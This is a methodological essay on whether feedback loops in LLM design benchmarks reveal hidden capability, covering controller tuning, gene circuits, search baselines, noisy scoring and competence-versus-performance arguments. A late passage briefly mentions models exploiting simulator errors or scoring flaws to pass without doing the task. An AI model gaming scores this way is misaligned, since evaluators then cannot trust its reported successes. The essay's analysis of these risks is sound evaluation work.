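Van Dijk and Vrkic's evaluation protocol gives the temperature and the token limit but no setting for hidden reasoning. Reasoning was probably off for the three Claude models. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says that users have to turn it on in the request. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, says that it doesn't work with a modified temperature, and van Dijk and Vrkic set the temperature to 0.7. If reasoning was on, its tokens counted toward the 2,048-token limit on the answer, so the model had less than that for reasoning, compared with 10,000 tokens in the example request in Anthropic's guide.

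The running times give some evidence of how much the other models reasoned. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.5 seconds for three answers and their simulations, or less than 2 seconds each, which leaves little time for long reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude models took 14 to 21 seconds per answer to produce a short JSON object, but this doesn't show that they were reasoning, because GPT-4o, which has no hidden reasoning, took about 10 seconds.

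The models could also have reasoned in their visible output. The benchmark software extracts the JSON object from whatever the model writes, so a model could have ignored the instruction to write only JSON and worked through the problem first without a penalty. Three gains take up a few dozen tokens, so the derivation above would fit easily within the token limit. The instruction therefore restricted models without hidden reasoning more than the token limit did. The limit could be the bigger problem for a model with hidden reasoning, because a long derivation might use up the allowance before the model wrote any JSON.

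During reinforcement learning, Van Dijk and Vrkic let their own small model reason before giving its design. They hoped it would do calculations such as finding an infection rate from a recovery rate and a reproduction number. This affects their comparison on modifying drug molecules, where the small model slightly outscored the best large model, because the small model had learned to reason before answering and the large models were instructed not to.

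The same instruction applied to every later turn, so it may have lowered the 20-turn scores as well. But a feedback loop offers a way around it. Over twenty turns a model can write up to 40,960 tokens, and each failed design stays in the context with its measurements, so the model can use them as working notes. A model that can't write "a gain of 4 overshoots by 16 percent, so try less" can submit a gain of 4 and read the overshoot in the report. Some of the improvement from feedback may come from this workaround, which a model with room to reason might not need.

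### Reasoning without a simulator

OpenAI's o3 always reasons before it answers, but it still gained considerably from feedback in the EngDesign experiments of Guo and colleagues. If a lack of reasoning explained the whole gain, o3 should have gained little. Some of its gain came from extra attempts, but too little reasoning in the first answer is a poor explanation for the rest.

A study of machine design suggests why reasoning may fall short. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models build vehicles, catapults and other machines in the computer game Besiege. The model writes a program that lists the parts and specifies where and in what orientation each one attaches to another. A physics simulator then runs the machine and measures, for example, how far it travels or throws a boulder. When allowed only one attempt, the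 model reasons about its design before writing the program.

The reasoning often described a sensible mechanism that the program then failed to build, for example because a wheel faced the wrong way or the holder for the boulder was on the wrong part. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with planning than with construction. The controller with the unexpected push was a similar case, since its plan was sound but had one consequence that was hard to foresee.

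Zhang and colleagues have an "inspector" model look for structural faults in a machine's design before any simulation. The first model to revise the design receives this critique, while later revisions rely on simulated results, such as the path of the boulder or a list of broken parts. They found that revisions using simulated results improved on one-attempt designs, especially when the results exposed a fault that a single edit could fix. A description of what the machine did helped more than a bare score, because a score rarely identified the faulty part.

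These gains also come partly from extra attempts. At each step the model proposes several edits, the simulator tests all of them, and the search continues from the best one. This procedure would improve results somewhat even if the model ignored the description of the last failure. So the study is better evidence that reasoning leaves physical errors uncorrected than of how much feedback alone contributes.

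### Another turn without new information

Giving a model more turns without any feedback on its answers also tests the value of extra work. If the model improves, its first answer didn't show everything it could do, and it can do better without feedback.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The paper also recommended comparing self-correction with methods that draw several answers from the model, much like the comparison with independent attempts. Developers have since trained models to check their work as they reason, so the result needed retesting.

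*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested it on 34 models. Its 1,000 problems come from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities, and each has a checklist of about ten criteria. An answer passes only if the grader, GPT-4.1, finds that it meets every criterion. In *self-refinement*, the model may revise its answer up to four times, and can choose to stop sooner, but gets no information about the grading. In *guided refinement*, it is told which criteria its last answer failed.

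Without feedback, the models' pass rates hardly improved, changing by −2.5 to +2.6 points between the first and fifth turns. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7 to 98.4 percent, and most of the large models exceeded 90 percent or came fairly close. GPT-5 reached only 79.0 percent, although its first answers were better than those of every other model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Lee and colleagues' scoring slightly disadvantages self-refinement. They grade the model's answer at a given turn, so a model can lose points by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. This can't happen in van Dijk and Vrkic's loop, because the run ends at the first success. But the pass rates stayed flat, so self-refinement can't have produced many new correct answers unless the models also lost about as many.

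For two models, Lee and colleagues also tested an intermediate condition, in which the model received the whole checklist but was not told which criteria it had failed. The table gives pass rates in percent. The first answers are the same in all three conditions because the model received the extra information only after giving them.

| Model | Information given after the first answer | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
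|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | failed criteria | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | whole checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | failed criteria | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can revise but can't tell what needs revising. A simpler explanation for much of the improvement at turn 2 is that the checklist describes what a good answer must contain, and the models didn't have it when they wrote their first answers. If the original prompt had included the checklist, they might have scored about 70 and 45 percent on the first attempt. The comparison doesn't include such an attempt.

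Between turns 2 and 5, Gemini gained 5 points when given the whole checklist and 18 when given the failed criteria, while Llama gained 3 and 27. Both kinds of feedback had already shown the models what the graders wanted, so these later gains are better evidence that learning about their own errors helps them. The gains are also much smaller than the headline improvement from 29.5 to 94.7.

Longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but more turns added little, however much it reasoned. This may be because asking a model to review its answer doesn't necessarily make it rethink the problem. DeepSeek-R1 used 70 percent fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and in an example Lee and colleagues give, it spent the third turn confirming that its solution was complete.

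RefineBench also has a rough comparison of first answers with and without long reasoning. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B passed 20.9 percent of the problems, and the reasoning version passed 16.0 percent. This is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because the two versions had different training and Lee and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which may have cut some answers short. The Gemini results are a cleaner comparison, because the same model reasoned for different lengths, and they favor reasoning.

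Self-refinement sometimes helps. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. In the programming experiments of Yen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 improved considerably when it was told only that its program was wrong, but that is still more information than a model gets in self-refinement.

### Vague and specific requests over twelve turns

The wording of the request could also matter. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran twelve-turn conversations with four models on 50 programming problems, 50 hard mathematics problems and 50 requests for scientific ideas. After the first turn, the prompt was either vague, such as a request to improve the answer, or specific. The specific prompts asked for faster or more readable code and, in mathematics, for more detail on each step or a different method. None of them contained information about whether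 the answer was right.

In programming, the first answer was the best. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 90 percent in one condition, and pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth turn while the programs grew longer. This decline doesn't show that models can't revise code, because from the second turn on, each prompt contained only the previous answer and the request, not the original problem. The model could easily drop a requirement that was no longer in the prompt. The models also kept changing programs that already worked. A loop that stopped at the first success would have kept Claude's 90 percent pass rate.

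The mathematics results suggest the opposite. Averaged over the prompts, Claude's score rose from 32.4 to 45.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 6.9 to 40.5 percent. Asking for more detail worked best, with final scores of 76 percent for Claude and 82 percent for Llama. That request adds no information about the problem, so a gain this large, if real, would mean that the first answers contained far too little reasoning, even though the first prompt told the models to reason step by step.

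However, the gain may not be real. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and it would be surprising if it solved four fifths of a set of olympiad-level problems by elaborating on its own mostly wrong solutions. The answers were graded by a Gemini model that could see all twelve turns and the correct solution. It rated the soundness of Llama's final reasoning at only 3.7 out of 10 on average. An exact check of the final answers would show how many of the late successes are genuine. Without that check, RefineBench is the stronger evidence, and it shows only small gains without feedback.

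### How much of the gap would remain

The likely answer depends on whether the model can rebuild the simulator. In Controls it can, because the task states the plant's equation and the benchmark computes the step response with SciPy, a free Python library. Van Dijk and Vrkic report about 25 milliseconds per simulation, so a model with a code interpreter could test a thousand sets of gains in under half a minute and submit the best. That single submission might well do better than the 35.7 percent that the models averaged after twenty turns, so the gap in Controls could disappear or even reverse.

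A gene circuit is harder but still feasible. Gillespie's algorithm is a short program, and for simple networks a formula gives the mean and variance. The model would still have to find a suitable network, and reasoning or private simulation may or may not be enough for that, so some of the gap in SSA would probably remain.

In the Perturbation domain, where the model chooses one gene to switch off, private work would help much less. The simulator uses a network of about a hundred known influences between genes, but van Dijk and Vrkic set the strengths themselves and added some noise to make the answer hard to derive. Even a model that knows which genes affect which can't compute the result without numbers that only the oracle can supply. The coding agents in the UserSWE experiments were in a similar position when a bug report left out details that only the user knew.

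The restrictions on the single attempt are a serious objection in Controls and a weaker one elsewhere. Long reasoning alone probably wouldn't remove the gain, judging by o3's improvement in engineering design. A code interpreter might remove it in domains where the model can simulate its own designs.

None of the five settings in van Dijk and Vrkic's benchmark tests this. An experiment that did would have the same models answer the same Controls and SSA tasks immediately, after written reasoning, and with tools, each with one submission and with twenty turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two of the original models, are well suited to it because Anthropic lets users turn their reasoning on or off. The evaluator should also count the simulations a model runs privately, since a model that runs a thousand before submitting has had far more feedback than one that gets twenty reports. If twenty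 turns still beat one submission by a wide margin when the model can reason at length, the ban on written reasoning can't be the main cause of the gain. If one tool-assisted submission does as well as twenty turns, the model needed a simulator, but not one run by the evaluator.

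## What the feedback and the search supply, and what the model supplies

The third premise says that feedback brings out ability the model already had. When a model solves a task after several reports from a simulator, the premise depends on how much of the success was the model's own. It would be wrong if the feedback contained the answer, or if a search program with no knowledge of the subject would have succeeded with the same reports. The score can also rise when the designs have not really improved, and then there is no success to explain.

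### How much the feedback gives away

Some kinds of feedback can steer a model much further than others. Suppose a failure can produce any of $r$ different reports, and the model follows a fixed plan in which the reports so far determine its next design. The plan has one design for turn 1, up to $r$ for turn 2, and up to $r^{t-1}$ for turn $t$. Over $T$ turns it can therefore reach at most

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{T-1}$$

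different designs. With a bare verdict, $r = 1$, because every failure produces the same report. Twenty turns then cover twenty designs, all of which the model could have listed in advance. If the report is "too high" or "too low", $r = 2$, and twenty turns can reach more than a million designs. Measurements with several digits allow far more.

But a detailed report can still leave the model to find most of the solution. In the earlier gene-circuit example, the simulator reports a variance near 20 when the target is 60, and the model has to propose producing molecules in batches. The simulator computed that variance from the submitted circuit alone, and would have reported the same number even if no solution existed. By contrast, someone who has the answer can write a hint that no simulator could produce. The table orders the main kinds of feedback roughly by how much they reveal.

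| Feedback after a failure | What its author needs to know | What remains for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | whether the answer passes | finding the error and correcting it |
| A user's complaint | how the product behaves | finding the cause and correcting it |
| Measurements from a simulator | what the submitted design does | working out which change would help |
| Failed tests with expected outputs | part of the answer key | writing code that gives those outputs |
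| Comments based on the grading criteria | what the grader wants | rewriting the answer to include it |
| A hint based on a finished solution | how to solve the task | often just following the instruction |

Yen and colleagues compared critics on tasks that required specialist knowledge. A critic without the grading criteria helped no more than starting over, while a critic with the criteria doubled the share of faults that the models repaired.

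### An interviewer who has the solution

Rontogiannis and colleagues, who conclude that single-turn benchmarks "severely underestimate" language models, used the most revealing kind of feedback. Their 55 programming tasks come from a benchmark called DevAI and mostly involve building machine-learning programs. Each task has several requirements, some of which depend on others. A program that trains a classifier, for example, must first load and clean the data. If a task has $m$ requirements and $g(r_j)$ is 1 when the program meets requirement $r_j$ and 0 otherwise, its score is

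$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(r_j)\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the program also meets every requirement that } r_j \text{ depends on}\right].$$

After each attempt, an interviewer model compares the program with a reference solution and writes hints. The loop ends when the interviewer judges that the program meets all the requirements, or after a set number of rounds. The table gives the average percentage of requirements that each model met, with GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer.

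| Model | Without hints | With hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 | −28.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.8 | 54.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0 | 45.6 | −9.5 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 | +0.9 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 | +8.3 |

Three of the five models improved and two got worse, and the average fell from 48.7 to 44.3 percent. Scores can fall because the evaluator grades the last version of a program, even if an earlier version was better. GPT-3.5 often failed to write out a complete program again after a hint, which Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute partly to how little text it can process at once. When they used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the interviewer, most models improved only slightly.

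These numbers don't support the word "severely". Even with hints from an interviewer that had the solution, the largest gain was about 8 points. Some of the smaller differences may be grading errors, since GPT-4o-mini did all the grading and marked even the reference solutions as meeting only 92.6 percent of the requirements. The models tested are old and mostly small, so newer ones might use the hints better. But even a larger gain from hints like these would be poor evidence for the third premise.

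All five models gained most on requirements about datasets and the software environment. Rontogiannis and colleagues explain that models often don't know where to find a recent or obscure dataset, and that hints based on the reference solution supply that information. A model that loads the right dataset after reading its name shows that it can follow an instruction, an ability that was already widely accepted. The researchers acknowledge that overly specific hints may reveal solutions.

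In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) obscured the prompts of existing coding benchmarks so that the model had to interact with a simulated user to succeed. Across 10 models and three datasets, the ranking often changed greatly between the ordinary and the interactive test. Some of the improvement after feedback must come from the user, who restores details that the researchers removed. But the models were also fairly robust to feedback that contained errors, which suggests that they use some judgment of their own and don't simply copy what the user tells them.

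A defender of the argument can reply that people get this kind of information in real work too. An engineer who tunes a motor has a sensor, a programmer has tests, and a customer can describe what went wrong. A benchmark without any such feedback measures performance under conditions few users would choose. The reply works well for instruments and complaints, because they are available even when nobody knows the solution.

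This reply works less well when the interviewer already has a finished solution. Someone with a working program rarely needs a model to write it again, although a colleague may know one useful fact, such as where the company stores its data. The reply also changes the claim. If the model needs the colleague's fact, the result reflects what the two can do together, and the score overstates the model's own contribution.

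### Finding an answer without understanding it

A very simple search can find a solution even when the reports it receives contain nothing about that solution. Take the motor from the controller example, with a single gain $K$ and a target overshoot of 10 percent. At level 1, the benchmark of van Dijk and Vrkic accepts a result within 30 percent of the target, which here means an overshoot between 7 and 13 percent. Gains between about 2.40 and 3.37 achieve that.

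Suppose the task allows any gain from 0 to 100. A program can use bisection, halving the range after each report as the player did in the earlier guessing game. It tries 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, which all overshoot too much, and then 3.125, which overshoots by 11.6 percent and passes.

Bisection is quick whenever the result rises or falls steadily with one number. Let $L$ be the length of the permitted range and $w$ the width of the part that passes. Each failure halves the range, and the half that remains still contains every passing value. After $t$ failures, therefore,

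$$w \le \frac{L}{2^t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \le \log_2 \frac{L}{w}.$$

Here $L/w$ is about 103, so the program must succeed by its seventh attempt. The only fact about motors it relies on is that overshoot rises with the gain, which it could discover by comparing two trials. A language model may understand control theory, but solving this task in five turns doesn't prove that it does.

When there are few options, a search that ignores the reports can still do well. In the Perturbation domain, the model chooses one of 51 genes to switch off. If exactly one gene meets the targets, twenty different guesses have a $20/51$ chance of finding it, or 39 percent. If two genes meet the targets, the chance of finding at least one is 64 percent.

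The models solved 48.8 percent of these tasks on average with a single answer, while a random answer would succeed 2 to 4 percent of the time if one or two genes pass. They must therefore encode a good deal of information about how the genes interact. Their rise to 94.3 percent over twenty turns is harder to interpret. A model that can narrow 51 genes to a shortlist of 20 can finish the task by elimination, using only the verdicts, so the feedback loop could be supplying everything beyond the shortlist.

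Random guessing has almost no chance of working in FBA, where the model chooses up to five of 95 reactions to disable in a bacterium. There are about 61 million possible choices, yet the models solved 94 percent of the tasks within twenty turns. There are also alternatives to a language model besides random guessing. Van Dijk and Vrkic mention OptKnock, a specialized method for this kind of problem from 2003.

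A fair baseline has the same oracle, the same reports and the same number of calls as the model. Random search shows what luck alone achieves, and a conventional optimizer shows what a good search achieves without knowledge of the subject. Van Dijk and Vrkic have the data for the weaker comparison, with random search. For every task, they generated a calibration file containing the success rate of a simple baseline, the scores of a random search with a fixed number of oracle calls, a label for whether the task is solvable, and a rough difficulty rating. They use the files to check that tasks are neither trivial nor impossible, but the paper doesn't report the success rates. With those rates, readers could see how much of each domain's 20-turn score came from tasks that random search also solves. Van Dijk and Vrkic leave the comparison with conventional solvers for later work.

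### Language models against other search methods

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) compares a language model with random search on two spacecraft problems. A small neural network steers the spacecraft, and the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the settings for training it, such as the number of example flights, the length of training and the size of the network. After each training run, the language model reads the score and the history of earlier runs and proposes new settings. Random search draws every setting at random, without using earlier results.

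In the rendezvous problem, the spacecraft has to reach a target, and the score is its average distance from the target at the end. In the docking problem, it must also avoid a sphere with a radius of 5 meters, and the score adds a penalty for time spent inside the sphere. Lower scores are better in both.

| Problem | Language model, best run | Random search, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | 0.094 (57 runs) | 0.635 (60 runs) |
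| Docking | 0.33 (23 runs) | 6.46 (24 runs) |

On the docking problem, no network from random search met the requirements for safety and successful docking, while networks trained with the language model's best settings met them in all ten repeated runs. Jain and Linares treat the rendezvous comparison as only suggestive, because the model's best settings used longer training than random search happened to try.

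The docking comparison also has a weakness. One setting turns on a filter that corrects the network's commands when the spacecraft would otherwise enter the sphere. The language model always kept the filter on, but random search left it off in more than half of its draws, and all of those networks entered the sphere. A slightly better search program, which kept the settings that had worked and changed a few at a time, would probably have left the filter on too.

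Jain and Linares also reset the model's changes one by one to see which mattered. For docking, only more example flights and longer training did. A person with some experience in machine learning might have made both changes before seeing any results, and so might the model. The experiment has no condition in which the model proposes settings without the scores, so it shows that the model beat a weak search but not how much the feedback contributed.

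Specialized solvers are much stronger competitors. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on seven kinds of space-planning problems, with five test cases of each kind. The agents had two hours per case, could write and run programs, and could submit plans to a verifier that checked them against the rules. The table compares the best agent's average score out of 100 on each kind of problem with the best results from existing solvers.

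| Problem | Best agent | Best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Earth observations | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Covering a region | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Placing relay satellites | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Revisiting targets often | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Scheduling communications | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Selecting photographs | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Taking pairs of images for 3D views | 68.9 | 96.1 |

Agents beat the solvers on four of the seven kinds of problem. The table shows the best of five agents, chosen after the fact, but it also uses the best available solver result for each case. Codex with GPT-5.4, which did best overall, beat the solvers on three kinds of problem. The solver results aren't proven optima, and there are only five cases per problem, so the narrow differences could easily reverse.

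The successful agents often wrote their own solver during the run and used the verifier to correct it. In one run, the verifier rejected a plan because a camera would point 30.041 degrees from straight down, over the limit of 30. The agent concluded that its orbit calculation didn't quite match the verifier's and switched to a more exact one. The error message contained the angle and the limit, and the model supplied the diagnosis and the repair, which illustrates the third premise.

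More feedback didn't guarantee a better result. On the paired-image problem, the agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro called the verifier an average of 47 times per case and scored 13.0, while Codex with GPT-5.4 called it about 9 times and scored 68.9. Wang and colleagues note that one point in the problem's instructions was ambiguous, which may have contributed to some failures. Still, if the scores depended mainly on the verifier's reports, we would expect the agent that read five times as many to have done better.

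A model's ability and the power of search can overlap. Bisection is a search, but a person chose it and wrote it down. Similarly, when an agent writes a search program suited to the problem, that program is part of what the model can do. It is less clear how much credit the model should get when the evaluator's harness runs the search and the model only supplies the next proposal.

### Comparison with Bayesian optimization

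Bayesian optimization is probably the best general baseline for tasks like controller tuning, in which each trial is expensive and the design consists of a few numbers. The optimizer fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far. For every untried design $x$, this model gives a predicted score $\mu_t(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$. One common version, called GP-UCB, then tries

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \left[\mu_t(x) + \kappa\,\sigma_t(x)\right],$$

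where $\kappa$ determines how strongly it favors designs about which it knows little. It begins near designs that might be good for all it knows, and concentrates on the best region as results come in. It has no knowledge of motors, cells or any other subject.

*LEAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced LEAPBench, a benchmark of iterative scientific design that includes this comparison. Pareto, the company that built it, summarizes the results in *Introducing LEAPBench*. The benchmark has 55 tasks, 45 from biology and 10 from education research. The model has 30 turns per task, and on each turn it proposes a design and receives a single number as its score. The score comes from the task's oracle, a statistical model fitted to published experiments.

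In the direct comparison, neither the language models nor GP-UCB saw the parameters' scientific names. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, beating GP-UCB on 64 percent of tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, at 11 percent. No model was ahead on more than half of the tasks by a statistically significant margin. The best language models were therefore at most about as good as an ordinary optimizer at searching by numbers alone.

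Without the names, a language model can't make full use of its knowledge of the subject, which should be its advantage. So Pareto also tested the models with the names restored. The names helped on the education tasks but more often hurt on the biology tasks. In six biology tasks, the most common design in the literature isn't the best one according to the oracle. On those tasks, the models chose the best design less often when they saw the names, and they kept proposing the familiar design even when the scores favored another.

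That result counts against the third premise, because if feedback brought out hidden knowledge of biology, a model that knew it was working on biology should have gained more from the scores. But each oracle is only a model of published data, so where the data are thin, the oracle may be wrong and the literature's usual choice right. The post is also a short summary by the benchmark's maker, so the size of the effect is unclear.

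An experiment on cells had a more favorable result. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose perturbations (changes made to cells) in a screening method that photographs the cells afterward, and revise its hypotheses after each round of results. Over 800 replicated experiments, the agent made 53.4 percent more discoveries per measured feature than a version that relied only on knowledge from pretraining. Earlier studies had suggested that such agents don't respond to experimental results. In this experiment, the results evidently added something to what the model knew, but this gain doesn't show that the model uses results better than an optimizer would.

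These comparisons lead to different conclusions for the two main domains. A Controls task requires three numbers, the reports give exact errors, and the response usually changes gradually with the gains. These conditions suit an ordinary optimizer, and I would not be surprised if one matched the models' 35.7 percent within twenty calls.

The SSA tasks are less suited to one, because a model may have to invent a network of reactions before there are any numbers to adjust. Van Dijk and Vrkic report that random search often failed completely on these tasks. The gains in SSA are therefore better evidence that the models contributed knowledge, if the successes were real.

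### Scores that rise without a better design

Some of the successes in SSA may be false, because the simulator's estimates vary randomly and a poor circuit can pass by luck. Suppose a task accepts any measured variance from 51 to 69, and a model submits a circuit whose true variance is 40. If the simulator uses 50 runs, the standard error is about 8, and the measured variance falls in the accepted range about 8 percent of the time.

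A single attempt with this circuit rarely passes. But if the simulator uses new random numbers each time, the chance that at least one submission of the same circuit passes is 36 percent after five submissions and 83 percent after twenty. A model that makes only small changes between turns, as van Dijk and Vrkic observed, comes close to resubmitting the same circuit.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores causes a similar error. If twenty designs are equally good and their measured scores are normally distributed around the true value, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. With five designs it will be about 1.2 too high, and with one design there is no bias.

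Jain and Linares found a case of this in the docking problem. The language model's best run scored 0.33, but ten more training runs with the same settings and different random numbers averaged 0.61. Another of the model's proposals, which used a larger network, averaged 0.38 and so was the better choice. Both were far better than the starting configuration, which averaged 8.45, so most of the improvement was genuine. Repeating the test for every accepted SSA design would show whether the same is true there. The Controls scores don't have this problem, because the simulator computes the motor's response exactly and gives the same result each time.

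An exact, repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. In AstroAgentBench, 9.1 percent of the 175 runs ended with a plan that broke no rules but was worth nothing, for example because it provided no useful service. Wang and colleagues scored these plans zero, but a benchmark that checked only the rules would have counted them as successes.

The danger is greater when the oracle is an estimate. Van Dijk and Vrkic classify the simulator for Controls as mathematically exact and the one for SSA as an exact solution of a simplified model. Their simulators for alloys and for switching off genes rely on approximations drawn from data. A design can score well on such a simulator because it falls where the approximation is poor. Van Dijk and Vrkic warn that training against such approximations may reward a model for exploiting their errors, although they saw no sign of it in their own training.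 A feedback loop carries a similar risk, since the model sees in every report which designs score well, including any that do so because of the simulator's errors.

A model might also cheat by using a flaw in the scoring system to pass without doing the task. Finding such a flaw takes real ability, which safety evaluators have good reason to study, but it is not the ability the task was meant to test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can design controllers or circuits therefore has to inspect the successful designs as well as count them.

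## What a single-shot score can and cannot stand for

Averaged over seven models, success on the controller tasks rose from about 2 percent on the first attempt to 36 percent within twenty turns. Even if feedback caused the whole rise and brought out something the models already had, the 2 percent could underestimate the same ability that the 36 percent reflects. Or it could accurately reflect a different ability, that of getting a design right without any measurements. The fourth premise, that the single-shot score underestimates capability, requires both scores to reflect the same ability. If they reflect different abilities, the single-shot score is accurate but doesn't measure how well a model works with feedback.

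If both scores measure one ability, models with better single-shot scores should generally do better with feedback too, and an evaluator could estimate either score from the other. If they measure two abilities, the models should rank differently on the two scores, by more than chance would explain and in a similar way from one set of tasks to the next. Both readings could be partly right, since knowledge of control theory probably helps on the first turn and on later ones.

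Van Dijk and Vrkic favor treating single-shot competence and the use of long feedback as two abilities, which they call "orthogonal". They point out that Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about one point apart on a single shot but 11 points apart after twenty turns. The order of the models also changed in Wu and colleagues' UserSWE experiments.

### Two abilities or one?

In statistics, "orthogonal" usually means uncorrelated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. For the seven models in van Dijk and Vrkic, the correlation between single-shot and 20-turn scores is 0.69, and the rank correlation is 0.41. At face value, the two scores seem related but not interchangeable.

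Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation of 0.69 precisely. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.14 to 0.95, which includes both no relation and a nearly perfect one. The result also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which came last in both settings. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.36. With forty models, a correlation of 0.69 would have an interval from about 0.48 to 0.82, which would rule out "orthogonal" in the strict sense of zero correlation.

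The change at the top of the ranking is uncertain too. Sonnet 4.5 led Opus 4.6 by 5.2 points in the single-shot setting, but after twenty turns Opus led by 6.5 points, solving 152 of the 200 tasks to Sonnet's 139. Each difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, if we treat the two models' results as independent. Random error in the scores also tends to weaken the measured correlation, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.69.

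Van Dijk and Vrkic support their claim with a plot of each model's gain from feedback against its single-shot score. The correlation in that plot is −0.02, which looks like good evidence that the two are unrelated. But the gain already contains the single-shot score. If $X$ is the single-shot score and $Y$ the 20-turn score, then

$$\text{Cov}(X,\, Y-X) = \text{Cov}(X, Y) - \text{Var}(X).$$

The correlation between first score and gain is zero when a model that starts one point higher also finishes one point higher on average. In these data it finishes 0.98 points higher, so the flat plot means that early leads tended to last, which fits the one-ability reading rather well. If first and final scores were unrelated, models with high first scores would tend to gain less, and with the spread of scores in this experiment the correlation would be about −0.57.

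The problem is harder to see when a comparison is between two gains. Yen and colleagues, for example, found a near-zero correlation between gains from independent attempts and gains from feedback. Three hypothetical models show how this can happen even if there is only one ability.

| Model | First attempt | Five independent attempts | Five attempts with feedback | Gain from independent attempts | Gain from feedback |
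|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Q | 40 | 70 | 95 | 30 | 55 |
| R | 70 | 90 | 100 | 20 | 30 |

R is the best model on all three scores and P is the worst, as we would expect if a single ability determined them. But the correlation between the gains from the two methods is −0.16, because scores can't rise above 100 and the methods help most at different levels of ability.

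Subtracting the same first-attempt score from two later scores can also create a correlation between the gains. If all three scores were unrelated and varied equally, the two gains would still have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation between gains is therefore a poor way to count abilities.

A better test would divide the domains into two halves. In each half, the evaluator would predict the models' 20-turn scores from their single-shot scores and note which models did better than predicted. If using feedback is a separate ability, these should be mostly the same models in both halves. The test would need many more than seven models. For now, the changes in ranking suggest that using feedback draws on something that the first attempt doesn't, but how much is unclear.

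### When a model counts as able

Suppose a model proposes eleven sets of controller gains that fail and a twelfth that meets every target. Whether the model could tune the controller from the start depends partly on what "could" means.

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. Fluent speakers make slips and lose track of long sentences even though they know the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. A failure shows missing competence only if it remains after the tester has removed obstacles that have little to do with the knowledge being tested.

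Two of Firestone's examples had opposite results. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float without support, the babies looked longer, as if surprised. So the babies knew something about gravity that watching them play did not show. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees' failure to speak probably reflected a real limit.

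Similar obstacles affect language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a study by Hu and Frank, who found that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities. The ban on written reasoning in the controller experiment is one such demand, and a model that fails under the ban but would succeed without it is in the same position as the babies.

Feedback does more than remove an obstacle. The babies learned nothing about gravity from the floating objects, but the simulator's reports give the model new information about how this particular motor responds. If Nim had mastered sign language after years of lessons, that would have shown that he could learn it, not that he knew it beforehand. Success on turn 12 likewise shows that the model can reach a working design with the help of eleven reports. To test the model's initial knowledge, an evaluator could ask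 questions that need no report, such as which gain to change if the response is too slow, and why.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability specifically for machine-learning models. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, over a range of tasks, the model succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was aiming at the task. The model is the trained network alone, while prompts, sampling settings and most surrounding software are background conditions.

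This definition partly favors the fourth premise because it requires only one suitable set of conditions to exist, so a single-shot failure doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. But the definition also requires reliability, which is demanding. The best model solved half of the controller tasks within twenty turns, so one success on turn 12 can't establish a general ability to tune controllers. The model might be reliable on the easier tasks, which would justify a narrower claim.

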